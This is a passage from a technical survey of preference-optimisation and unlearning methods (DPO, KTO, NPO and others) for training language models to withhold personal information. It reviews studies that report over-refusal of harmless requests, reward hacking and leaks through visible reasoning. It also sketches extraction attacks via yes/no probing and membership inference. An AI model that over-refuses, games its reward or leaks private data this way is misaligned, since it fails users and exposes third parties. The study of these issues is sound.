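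"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and KTO did as well or better. On Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after discarding 90 percent of the desirable answers. The case for the shape of the loss is also empirical. The paper acknowledges that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money, but replacing the σ curve with DPO's logarithmic one lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 11 points. None of these experiments measured whether a model withholds information.

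### Confident secrets and the fading gradient

The gradient of the KTO loss for one answer is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad z = r - z_0$$

with a minus sign for desirable answers and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The product σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) is largest, at 0.25, when an answer sits exactly at the reference point, and it shrinks as the answer moves away in either direction. With β at 0.1 it is 0.20 at a distance of 10 and 0.007 at a distance of 50. In the worked example it is still 0.25 for the refusal and 0.21 for the disclosure.

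When the model gets a pair badly wrong, DPO gives that pair close to the maximum weight, whereas KTO gives such an answer almost no weight. This makes KTO less sensitive to mistaken labels, but KTO may underfit when the label is right and the example is merely hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

Distance in the KTO formula means change relative to the reference model, and every log-ratio starts at zero. An address that the model gives with a probability of 0.99 therefore starts with the same factor, 0.25, as one that it gives with a probability of 0.01, so the formula does not support the conclusion that KTO neglects the secrets a model has memorized best.

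The model's confidence also affects the last term of the gradient, which DPO and NPO share. If a token has probability p, raising its score by a small amount changes its log-probability by 1 − p times that amount. For a token at 0.999 the multiplier is 0.001, so training at first has very little effect on a confidently stated secret. Within a single answer, training also acts mainly on the tokens the model is less sure about. These may well be the opening words rather than the address, which would favour a shallow refusal.

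The loss on a disclosure can also fall because the reference point z₀ rises. Suppose the model drifts so far on the rest of the data that z₀ reaches 50, while the disclosure of Lindqvist's address remains exactly as likely as before training. The disclosure's distance is now −50, its loss is 0.007 and its factor is about a fortieth of its starting value. Its loss is as low as it would be if the model had learned to avoid the disclosure.

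### Instability, and the value of harmless examples

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, may have had a similar problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse toxic requests in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. Under KTO, the implied rewards oscillated and the KL divergence suddenly jumped. They suspect the jump led the model to concentrate on desirable answers and underfit the undesirable ones. Supervised fine-tuning before KTO prevented it.

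They also tried a modified loss, KTO-S, which gives z₀ the same sign as the log-ratio before adding the two. The distance then becomes |r| + z₀ for every answer, so all steps get smaller as the model drifts, which would explain the steadier training they observed. This change would not help with a neglected secret, because an answer with a log-ratio near zero is still at least z₀ away from the point where the gradient is largest. Without prior fine-tuning, KTO-S performed about as well as KTO on their tests. With prior fine-tuning, the KTO-S model refused 4.1 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.0 percent for KTO.

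Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, but that too high a rate makes both desirable and undesirable answers less likely. DPO's displacement problem can therefore also occur in KTO, though through a different mechanism.

The Singlish experiment shows more about data than about stability. Half of its 25,000 prompts were harmless and had only one answer each, so DPO could not use them.

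| Training | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3 | 30.6 |

KTO told the two kinds of request apart far better than DPO because its training data included harmless examples. Without them, it refused even more harmless prompts than DPO, as the last row shows. A developer could give DPO the same information by writing a second, worse answer to each harmless prompt. KTO saves that work, which matters when harmless requests vastly outnumber sensitive ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning also did very well here, as Lim and colleagues note. These results cover only one model and one kind of harm, and refusing toxic requests may not work the same way as refusing to give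 out an address.

DPO and KTO also behave differently when labels contradict each other. Suppose 55 percent of annotators think an assistant should withhold an address in a borderline case and 45 percent think it should share it. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the optimal model under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of withholding by (0.55/0.45)<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1. The reference model in the worked example favours disclosure 30 to 1, so the trained model would still favour it about 4 to 1, against the majority. At least in the two-answer setting of their proof, a KTO step with equal weights always moves towards the majority answer, though the majority may not be the right judge of a privacy question.

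### Dropping the preferred answer

Unlearning research also came to use preference losses. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training lowers −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) for each answer, while gradient ascent raises it for answers in the forget set, the data the model is supposed to lose. This quantity has no upper limit, so gradient ascent never converges. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that it soon ruins the model, which starts to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

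Their alternative starts from DPO. A forget set contains questions and true answers but no refusals, so each example supplies a rejected answer y⁻ without a preferred one. Deleting the preferred answer's term from the DPO loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

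The factor 2/β only rescales the loss. The gradients of the two methods, for one example, are

$$\text{gradient ascent: } \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x), \qquad \text{NPO: } \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> in the fraction are the two models' probabilities for y⁻. Both methods push in the same direction. The fraction, NPO's weight, equals 1 at the start and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.69 once the disclosure has dropped from 0.60 to 0.001, and 0.02 once it has become 10<sup>20</sup> times less likely, which is not an extreme figure for an answer of many tokens. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

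Gradient ascent causes collapse because its steps don't shrink as the private answer becomes less likely. Even when a token's probability is negligible, lowering its score reduces its log-probability by as much as before. Training therefore keeps changing weights that the model's other answers depend on, even after the model can no longer give the address. NPO's updates mostly stop at that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. Ignoring constants, going from 100 steps to 10,000 would move the weights 100 times as far under gradient ascent and roughly twice as far under NPO. The proof covers only a simple classifier and requires forget examples that barely overlap, so it helps explain the result in language models but doesn't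 guarantee it.

The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors. Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the profiles, then tried to make it forget some of them. They compared the result with a model never trained on those profiles, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss (ordinary training on the data to keep) passed this test while keeping the model useful. Gradient ascent, DPO and KTO all failed the test.

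The test behind that ranking penalises methods that teach a model to refuse, because it compares them with a model that never saw an author's profile and so makes up answers about the author. NPO's successes were likewise fluent sentences with the wrong facts. Applied to Lindqvist's address, NPO might produce another plausible address, which could belong to a stranger. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) instead treats wrong facts as obfuscation and refusal as the mark of true unlearning. Neither kind of answer shows whether the weights still hold the address, but an honest refusal is clearly better than a false address for the person who asks.

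### An objection to the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), who include three of the four people who introduced NPO, object in *Simplicity Prevails* to how NPO measures progress. Suppose a model gives Lindqvist's address with a probability of 0.60 and a more obscure person's with a probability of 0.0006, and NPO makes each a thousand times less likely. The two examples now have the same loss and the same weight, because NPO measures only change from the reference model. But Lindqvist's address needs more training, since it is still as likely as the other address was before training.

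A second criticism of NPO is that it behaves like gradient ascent early in training, because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model and every example therefore has a weight close to 1. Fan and colleagues observed a large early drop in usefulness on TOFU. They also found that NPO handled short answers worse. Its forget quality, the p-value described above, was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. This weakness matters for contact details, which are short unless the model puts them in a long reply.

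Their method, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y⁻| is the number of tokens and γ is an optional margin, normally set to zero. The gradient weight now depends on the answer's current probability. If β is 1 and each token of an address has a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.95 divided by the length. At 0.3 per token, it is 0.46 divided by the length. From the first step, training therefore gives the most weight to the secrets the model is most likely to reveal, and dividing by length stops long answers from dominating.

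When models were trained to forget 5 percent of the TOFU authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.79, with almost the same usefulness (0.58 and 0.57, down from 0.62 before unlearning). Forget quality is a p-value, and both scores are well above the 0.05 threshold, so the gap between them matters less than it seems to. The better argument for SimNPO is that it corrects NPO's weakness on short and strongly memorised answers, which is what most PII consists of.

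### Putting a refusal in place of the true answer

A developer can also keep DPO by writing a preferred answer for each question in the forget set. This method, relabelled DPO, uses a refusal or a version of "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. A simpler variant trains only on the preferred answer. Relabelled pairs avoid the near-identical answers that caused the worst displacement under DPO.

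Researchers usually draw the replacement answers from a list of templates, and often give the wording too little thought. The list in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) includes "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false for the data in question. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses claims of ignorance for the TOFU authors but copyright refusals for a set of safety prompts, where copyright is irrelevant. For a home address, "I can't share that" has the advantage of being true whether or not the weights still contain the address.

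The main danger of training on a few dozen interchangeable "I don't know" answers is that the model may learn to give them to any question, since they are easy to learn and always fit. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with DPO or directly on "I don't know" answers often claimed ignorance of common knowledge. Fan and colleagues measured how much the model's answers to questions about real authors overlapped with the correct ones. Training on "I don't know" answers cut this score from 0.93 to 0.65, while NPO kept it at 0.91. On the invented authors that the model was supposed to remember, however, NPO did slightly worse, with the score falling from 0.98 to 0.47, compared with 0.55 for "I don't know" training. Methods that don't use template answers can therefore also damage neighbouring knowledge.

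Models that reason before they answer need replacement text for the reasoning as well as the answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared a flat refusal inside the reasoning with a reasoned path that ends in uncertainty. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors in the benchmark, the reasoned version averaged 0.60 across the benchmark's measures and the flat refusal averaged 0.48. The paper's explanation is that the reasoned path blocks lines of inference that could rebuild the answer. It also trains the model to express doubt about something it may well know, which is awkward if developers rely on the reasoning to check the model.

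### IPO, ORPO and SimPO

Three other losses keep the preference pair but change what training does with it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) answers a worry that DPO never stops widening the gap between the two answers. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), its inventors feared that DPO would end in a model that always gives the same answer. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

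$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5. The trained model in the worked example has a gap of 10.20, so IPO would reduce it towards 5. At that target, the refusal would be only about 5 times as likely as the disclosure, because the disclosure was 30 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the general condition. If the reference model's log-odds for the rejected answer over the preferred one exceed the target, the rejected answer remains more likely even in a model with zero IPO loss. With a target of 5, this happens when the reference odds are above 148 to 1. The odds for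 a strongly memorised address could easily exceed that limit, so a developer who uses IPO for privacy should check the reference model's odds before choosing β.

SimPO, the source of SimNPO's loss, trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin. ORPO combines ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer with a penalty based on the two answers' odds. Neither needs a reference model, which saves memory.

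| Method | Data needed | Reference model | What the loss constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Gap between the two log-ratios, with no upper limit |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | The same gap, held near a fixed target |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Gap in log-probability per token, with a margin |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Probability of the preferred answer, and the ratio of the two answers' odds |
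| KTO | Single labelled answers | Yes | Each log-ratio relative to a shared reference point |
| NPO | Rejected answers | Yes | Log-ratio of the rejected answer |
| SimNPO | Rejected answers | No | Log-probability per token of the rejected answer |

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference model. The displaced model from the DPO example, with the refusal at 0.01 and almost all the probability outside the pair, therefore has the same IPO loss as the intended model. It also has the same SimPO loss if the two answers are equally long. ORPO gives the two models different losses because its supervised term directly rewards a high refusal probability, much as the extra SFT term does in DPO.

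## How well preference training reduces disclosure

If labelers judge preference data for helpfulness, they will often prefer an answer that supplies a phone number to one that declines to. Preference training can therefore make a model leak more private information, as it did in early tests.

### General preference data and leakage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which does not focus on privacy. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the result with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

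The privacy test has 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 types of personal information. Some of the details come from the Enron emails and others are random. In the published example, the system prompt tells the model that phone numbers are private and not to reveal them. The user then lists four people with their phone numbers and asks for one of them. After preference training, leakage was 12 percent higher on average across the four models and both algorithms. Most of the increase came from the DPO or PPO stage, whereas the same models' increase in stereotyped answers came mainly from supervised fine-tuning.

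Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness comparisons makes a model more inclined to comply with the latest request without improving its understanding of why privacy matters. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since training only uses the rejected answers at the DPO or PPO stage. But they didn't test the explanation directly by retraining the models without the helpfulness examples.

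All the numbers were in the prompt, so this test measures contextual disclosure and does not measure disclosure of memorised addresses. It is also an unusual case, because the person asking had just typed in the number, so the models disobeyed an instruction without telling anyone anything new. The result is still a good reason not to rely on general preference data to teach withholding.

### Pairs that reward withholding, and pairs that don't

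The obvious remedy is to add pairs in which the better answer withholds something. Such pairs alone can teach blanket refusal, so the training set also needs contrast cases, in which the refusal is the worse answer. For Marta Lindqvist, a small set might look like this:

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for her private email address | Declines | Gives the address |
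| A stranger asks who used to run the choir | Names her | Refuses to discuss her |
| Lindqvist, signed in to her own account, asks which email address the company has on file | Gives the address | Declines |
| A courier with a parcel for her asks where to deliver it | Gives the street address | Declines |

The second row trains the model to keep stating public facts, the third to give a person her own data, and the fourth to share data with a legitimate recipient. The last two work only if the model has reliable evidence of who is asking, such as the result of an account check that the company's software adds to the prompt. Typing "I'm Marta Lindqvist" doesn't prove identity, and pairs that reward disclosure on such a claim would teach the model to accept it from anyone. A public chatbot seldom has better evidence, so for memorised data, the useful examples of people requesting their own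 data are mostly ones where the user supplies the detail, for example by giving the model their phone number to put at the top of a letter.

The rejected answer in the first row contains the secret. Lindqvist asked the company to stop spreading her address, but to train the refusal, the company has copied the address into a file that annotators and contractors may open. The company could use an invented address instead, but DPO would then make the invented address less likely, and the real one would become less likely only if the refusal generalised. Sampling the rejected answer from the model would capture the disclosure it actually produces, but would store the real address again.

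### PrivacyMind

In *PrivacyMind*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to train Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on medical questions and answers without the models learning the names in them. They used DPO, which had appeared that same year. An automatic tool tagged names, organisations and addresses. The preferred answer replaced the tagged words with placeholders, and the rejected answer was the original text. They measured leakage as the share of tokens in the model's answers that counted as personal information.

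Across three datasets and both model sizes, DPO reduced this share by between 3.6 and 13.5 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of medical flashcards, it lowered the smaller model's share from 2.3 percent of tokens to 2.0 percent. Deleting the tagged words before training cut leakage much further, by 32 to 62 percent, but the answers matched the reference answers less well. Xiao and colleagues recommend instruction tuning with examples, a form of supervised training. Its best version cut the smaller model's leakage on the flashcards by 48.4 percent, compared with 13.0 percent for DPO.

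That comparison gives instruction tuning an advantage that DPO did not have. The instruction-tuning text contains both the original answer and a protected version, each under its own label, and the system returns only the protected version to the user. The model still learns to write the private version, which is removed by a step outside the model.

Xiao and colleagues attribute DPO's weak result to a shortage of preference data and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. The preference pairs may be another cause, since each consists of a text and a copy with a few words blanked out, which are similar enough to risk likelihood displacement. The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of the model before DPO, one saying it had already been trained on the cleaned answers and the other saying it had been trained without any privacy measures,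 so it's unclear how much leakage DPO had left to remove.

PrivacyMind's stated aim was to teach models to protect personal information according to context. The paper contrasts "Bill Gates founded Microsoft", which violates nobody's privacy, with a sentence about a named patient's hospital visit. But the automatic tagging tool used to build the training pairs would mark the name in both sentences, so the pairs contained no examples of this distinction and taught the models to hide names in general. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that automatic tagging stands in for labels that a company or its users would choose.

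### Refusing to discuss particular people

In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked with facts a model had already memorised. They took 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80 percent of the questions correctly for 466 of them. The researchers chose a tenth of these people, about 47, to protect, and the model was supposed to keep answering questions about the rest. They used half of each person's questions for training and the other half for testing.

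The forget score is the percentage by which accuracy fell on questions about the protected people. The retain score is the percentage of the original accuracy that remained on questions about everyone else. In the results below, each method also included ordinary training on answers about these other people.

| Training on the protected people | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers | 89.7 | 60.6 |
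| DPO, "I don't know" preferred to the true answer | 32.1 | 81.4 |
| NPO | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Refusals that name the person | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| Refusals that name the person, plus swapped-name questions | 81.1 | 76.3 |

The last two rows show Liu and colleagues' own method, which is also supervised. Its refusals include the person's name, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name, so that the model can connect refusing with particular people. They made the swapped-name questions by replacing the person in a question with someone else. If the new person was protected, the answer was a refusal; otherwise, it was the original model's answer. The same question therefore appeared with both kinds of answer, so the model had to choose between them based on the name.

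After DPO, the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy on questions about protected people, and NPO did about as badly. Since the test questions were new, DPO may have barely suppressed the training answers, or it may have suppressed them without affecting other questions about the same person. All the methods used the same learning rate and five passes over roughly 470 questions about protected people. Results from one configuration don't show that DPO can't prevent disclosure, but they don't support the idea that DPO is the stronger choice when there is little data.

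Over-refusal was severe even with the best method in the table, where the model lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy on people it was meant to discuss. When Liu and colleagues left out the training on other people, the forget score reached 100 but the retain score fell to 0.06, so the model gave almost no correct answers about anyone.

The retain score also depended on the number of protected people. In a version of the experiment with a different retain loss, protecting 1 percent of the 466 people, or about five, gave a score of only 28.5, compared with 67.6 when 5 percent were protected. Liu and colleagues used no more examples about other people than about protected people, so a short list of protected people also meant few contrast cases. A company that has received five complaints is in the same position and should use far more contrast cases than complaints, although the paper does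 not test how many would be enough.

The people in this dataset are public figures, and the questions cover topics such as nationality and awards. The method protects a person by making the model refuse every question about them, and Liu and colleagues concede that it cannot separate harmful details from harmless ones. A model trained this way would withhold Lindqvist's email address but also refuse to say who ran the choir, so it would fail the second row of the earlier table.

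### How the number of privacy pairs matters

A developer who already trains on general preference data might add some privacy pairs to it. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested this by varying the number of privacy pairs while keeping the DPO loss, the adapter settings and 1,000 ordinary preference pairs the same. Half of the ordinary pairs concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness.

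Yang and colleagues invented 100 private identifiers and built 538 privacy pairs from them. In each pair, the preferred answer withheld an identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. Each identifier appeared in one, five or ten pairs. The training pool contained either none of these pairs, half of them, all of them, or two copies of each, and every run lasted 100 steps. They ran the experiment five times on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and three times on a compressed version of Gemma 2 2B.

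In the results below, helpfulness and harmlessness are each the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability per token than the other answer. For the planted identifiers, the measure is the average log-probability per token that the model gave the rest of each identifier after seeing the first part.

| Privacy pairs | Helpfulness, 270M | Harmlessness, 270M | Identifiers, 270M | Helpfulness, 2B | Harmlessness, 2B | Identifiers, 2B |
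|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.579 | 0.461 | −7.95 | 0.611 | 0.444 | −7.35 |
| 269 | 0.580 | 0.441 | −9.49 | 0.616 | 0.431 | −11.76 |
| 538 | 0.580 | 0.436 | −9.71 | 0.609 | 0.431 | −12.62 |
| 1,076 | 0.588 | 0.427 | −10.64 | 0.598 | 0.489 | −31.91 |

The identifiers became less likely as the number of privacy pairs rose, and helpfulness hardly changed. Harmlessness fell steadily in the smaller model. In the larger model it dipped and then rose, but the rise varied so much between runs that it may be noise. Every harmlessness figure is below 0.5, worse than choosing at random, so neither model had learned much harmlessness that the privacy pairs could damage.

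These results don't show that DPO can suppress a memorised secret, because the models had not memorised the identifiers. These were absent from the baseline training data, and the paper describes no earlier training stage that introduced them. A log-probability of −7.35 is a probability of about 1 in 1,550 per token, so even the untreated model was very unlikely to complete an identifier. Lindqvist's company, by contrast, starts with a model that readily gives her address.

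In this experiment, training made the strings in the rejected answers less likely rather than teaching the models the secrets they contained. Yang and colleagues did not test unseen identifiers, so it is unclear whether the models learned to avoid only these 100 or anything in the same format.

The effect of adding privacy pairs is also hard to separate from the effect of training less on helpfulness and harmlessness. Privacy pairs made up 21 percent of the pool at the lowest dose and 52 percent when there were 1,076 of them. Since every run had 100 steps, a larger dose left less training on the ordinary pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest a control that would replace ordinary pairs with privacy pairs and keep the total fixed. This would separate the effect of the pool's makeup from that of its size, but it would still reduce the amount of ordinary training.

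### Training an assistant that uses tools

An assistant can work out a sensitive fact that appears nowhere in its input. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then writes a report for the user's manager that mentions a possible job search, which no single source revealed and the report did not need.

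The dataset contains 1,000 such cases. In each, the model chooses from six tools, receives recorded results from those it picks, and must complete an ordinary task. An answer counts as a leak if it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average and leaked in 88.6 percent. The leak rate rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion depended on two sources to 93.4 percent when it depended on five.

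The TOP-Align training method has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 answers that finish the task without revealing the conclusion. Some are real model outputs, some are corrected outputs, and a stronger model or a person wrote the rest. The second stage is DPO on 1,800 pairs in which the preferred answer is always safe and useful. The rejected answer states or implies the conclusion in 845 pairs and includes unnecessary private details in 569. In the other 386 pairs, the contrast cases (21 percent of the set), it refuses or avoids a task that the model could have done safely.

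Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way and tested it on 500 new cases.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Tasks completed (%) | Answers that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 78.4 |
| Best of three privacy prompts | 97.8 | 74.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 97.4 | 64.8 |

Out of 500 cases, the full method prevented 68 leaks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 7. This is the best evidence so far that preference pairs can reduce disclosure without teaching a model to refuse everything. The gain is modest, though, because the trained model still leaked in almost two thirds of the cases.

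Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 7.2 points of the 13.6-point fall in leakage and DPO for the remaining 6.4. The total fall is clear, but DPO's share is less certain because each leakage rate, measured on 500 cases, has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The comparison also lacks a run in which the model received more supervised training in place of DPO. Any further training on safe answers might have produced some of the extra improvement.

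The completion rate shows that the model still completed the tasks, but it is a narrow check on over-refusal because none of the tasks required it to state the sensitive conclusion. A model trained on these pairs might withhold that conclusion even from a user who asks directly what her own records suggest about her health and is entitled to an answer.

All the TOP-Align runs had the model's reasoning mode switched off. Prompts alone worked much better with reasoning on. Averaged over four models on the main benchmark, the best prompt cut leakage from 81.4 to 69.8 percent, though completion also fell, from 97.9 to 94.2 percent. Training may therefore have a smaller advantage over prompting for models that reason before they answer.

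### Unfamiliar prompts

Qiao and colleagues built their 500 new test cases with the same procedure as the cases behind the training data. Liu and colleagues likewise tested new questions in the same style as the old ones. Real users will ask in ways that neither procedure would produce.

The closest comparison of training methods on unfamiliar prompts measured general safety rather than privacy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compares versions of one fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model trained with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mix of ordinary instructions and about 10,800 safety examples. The familiar test used other prompts from the same safety dataset, and the unfamiliar test used 700 prompts from a second dataset and 1,000 from a third. A larger model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 98.4 percent of safety judgments.

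DPO and PPO did better on safety than KTO and ORPO and were more robust to the change of prompts. ORPO was the weakest of the four, and its performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts. KTO did well on factual accuracy.

The safety score combines how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and a general judgment of harmlessness. That judgment covers privacy along with many other topics, such as stereotypes and ethics, so a model could score well overall and still disclose people's addresses.

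The ranking also conflicts with the Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues, where KTO did better than DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The data may explain the difference. Only KTO could use the unpaired harmless examples in the Singlish experiment, whereas Janiak and colleagues selected safety examples with one safe and one unsafe answer, which suit DPO. A company choosing between the two methods should probably first check whether its contrast cases come in pairs. PrivacyMind, *Learning to Refuse*, TOP-Align and the experiment with planted identifiers all used DPO, so they provide no direct evidence about KTO and private information.

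### Exposure of the preference data

Privacy pairs may contain real secrets, so it matters whether an outsider can find out what was in them. In a membership inference attack, an attacker takes a candidate example and tries to determine whether the model trained on it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) adapts this attack to preference data, where the attacker may have a prompt with the preferred answer, the rejected answer, or both.

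They argue that DPO exposes its preference data more than PPO does, because each DPO step changes the language model's probabilities for the exact text of the preference pairs, while in PPO the pairs affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. Their proof makes strong simplifications, including dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but DPO models were also more vulnerable in their experiments on two real datasets.

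Yang and colleagues used a version of this attack on their Gemma 2 2B models. It gives each pair the score

$$s = \big[\bar\ell_\theta(y^+) - \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)\big] - \big[\bar\ell_\theta(y^-) - \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)\big]$$

where ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token of an answer to the prompt. Apart from the averaging, this is the gap between log-ratios that DPO training widens, so pairs from the training set should tend to score higher. The measure of success is the probability that a random training pair scores above a random unused pair (the AUROC), and 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

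The attack scored 0.80 on the model trained without privacy pairs and around 0.60 to 0.63 on models trained with them. Mixing in privacy pairs lowered the overall score because the attack scored close to 0.5 on them at every dose. At the highest dose, it still scored 0.81 on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, about the same as without privacy pairs. At the lowest dose, helpfulness and harmlessness pairs did become harder to identify (0.66 and 0.68), but the groups were small, with as few as 17 training pairs.

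The result on privacy pairs may be near random because the pairs share a format, so a model that has learned to prefer withholding will score unused pairs as high as used ones. That would be a good sign for generalisation. A more specific attack might still work. Someone who suspects that Lindqvist's address was in a rejected answer could compare it with a hundred invented addresses. If training lowered the real address's probability much more than the others', that drop would identify it. The attacker would need probabilities from both the trained model and its reference model, which are available when a company publishes the weights of both but usually not through a chat service.

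### Answers that give away a secret indirectly

An ordinary user may be able to extract private information without seeing the model's probabilities. A model can refuse to state an address and still answer questions about it, such as whether it ends in ".org" or whether its first letter comes before M. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among about a million. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model says "no" to every wrong guess and declines to comment on the right one, it confirms that guess. The refusals in *Learning to Refuse* have the same problem, since a model that declines to discuss one person but talks freely about others reveals who is protected.

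Privacy pairs can cover some of the questions whose answers depend on Lindqvist's address, but no set of pairs can cover them all. The training set should include wrong guesses at the address as well as right ones, with the same preferred answer to both, so that the model's reply doesn't reveal whether a guess is right.

Models can also disclose private information in their reasoning. Qiao and colleagues examined 4,000 outputs from four models with reasoning switched on and found 440 in which the sensitive conclusion appeared in the visible reasoning but not in the final answer. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted all 440 as successes.

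## Whether the information is removed or only withheld

A leakage rate of zero after refusal training shows only that the model withheld the private information in the answers collected. If Marta Lindqvist's company measured that rate and told her it had deleted her address from the model, the test wouldn't support its claim.

### Two definitions and three models

A model withholds information, relative to a set of prompts, if it never states the information in response to them, or does so less often than a chosen limit. The definition has to specify the prompts because the same model can withhold an address when asked in English and give it when asked in Swedish. Information is removed if nobody can recover it from the weights by any reasonable means, including unusual prompts, repeated sampling, analysis of the model's internal activity and a small amount of further training.

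The baseline for recovery attempts is a model that never learned the address. After each attempt, the real address should rank among matched decoys about where it would in that model. It should not rank far below the decoys, because that would also identify it.

Here is how the definitions apply to three models that receive a request for Lindqvist's address:

| Model | Withholding | Removal |
|---|---|---|
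| Refuses | Yes, for the prompts tested | Unknown |
| Gives a false address | Yes, for the prompts tested | Unknown |
| Never trained on the address | Yes, apart from lucky guesses | Nothing to remove |

A false address, like the wrong facts that NPO produced, doesn't show that the model has lost the real one. The third model could also learn to refuse in the same words as the first, and then a tester couldn't tell them apart by their answers to that request. If a tester recovers the information and guessing can't explain it, the information wasn't removed, but a failed attempt shows only that the tester's method didn't work.

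### The argument for fragility

The usual argument that refusal training leaves the secret in place, and that a later update may bring it out, has four premises.

| Premise | Status | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss depends only on the probabilities of answers | True by definition for DPO, KTO and NPO | An added loss term that acts on the weights or internal activity |
| Many settings of the weights give the same answers to the training prompts, and only some of them hold the secret | Provable by construction | A constraint that excludes every setting that holds the secret |
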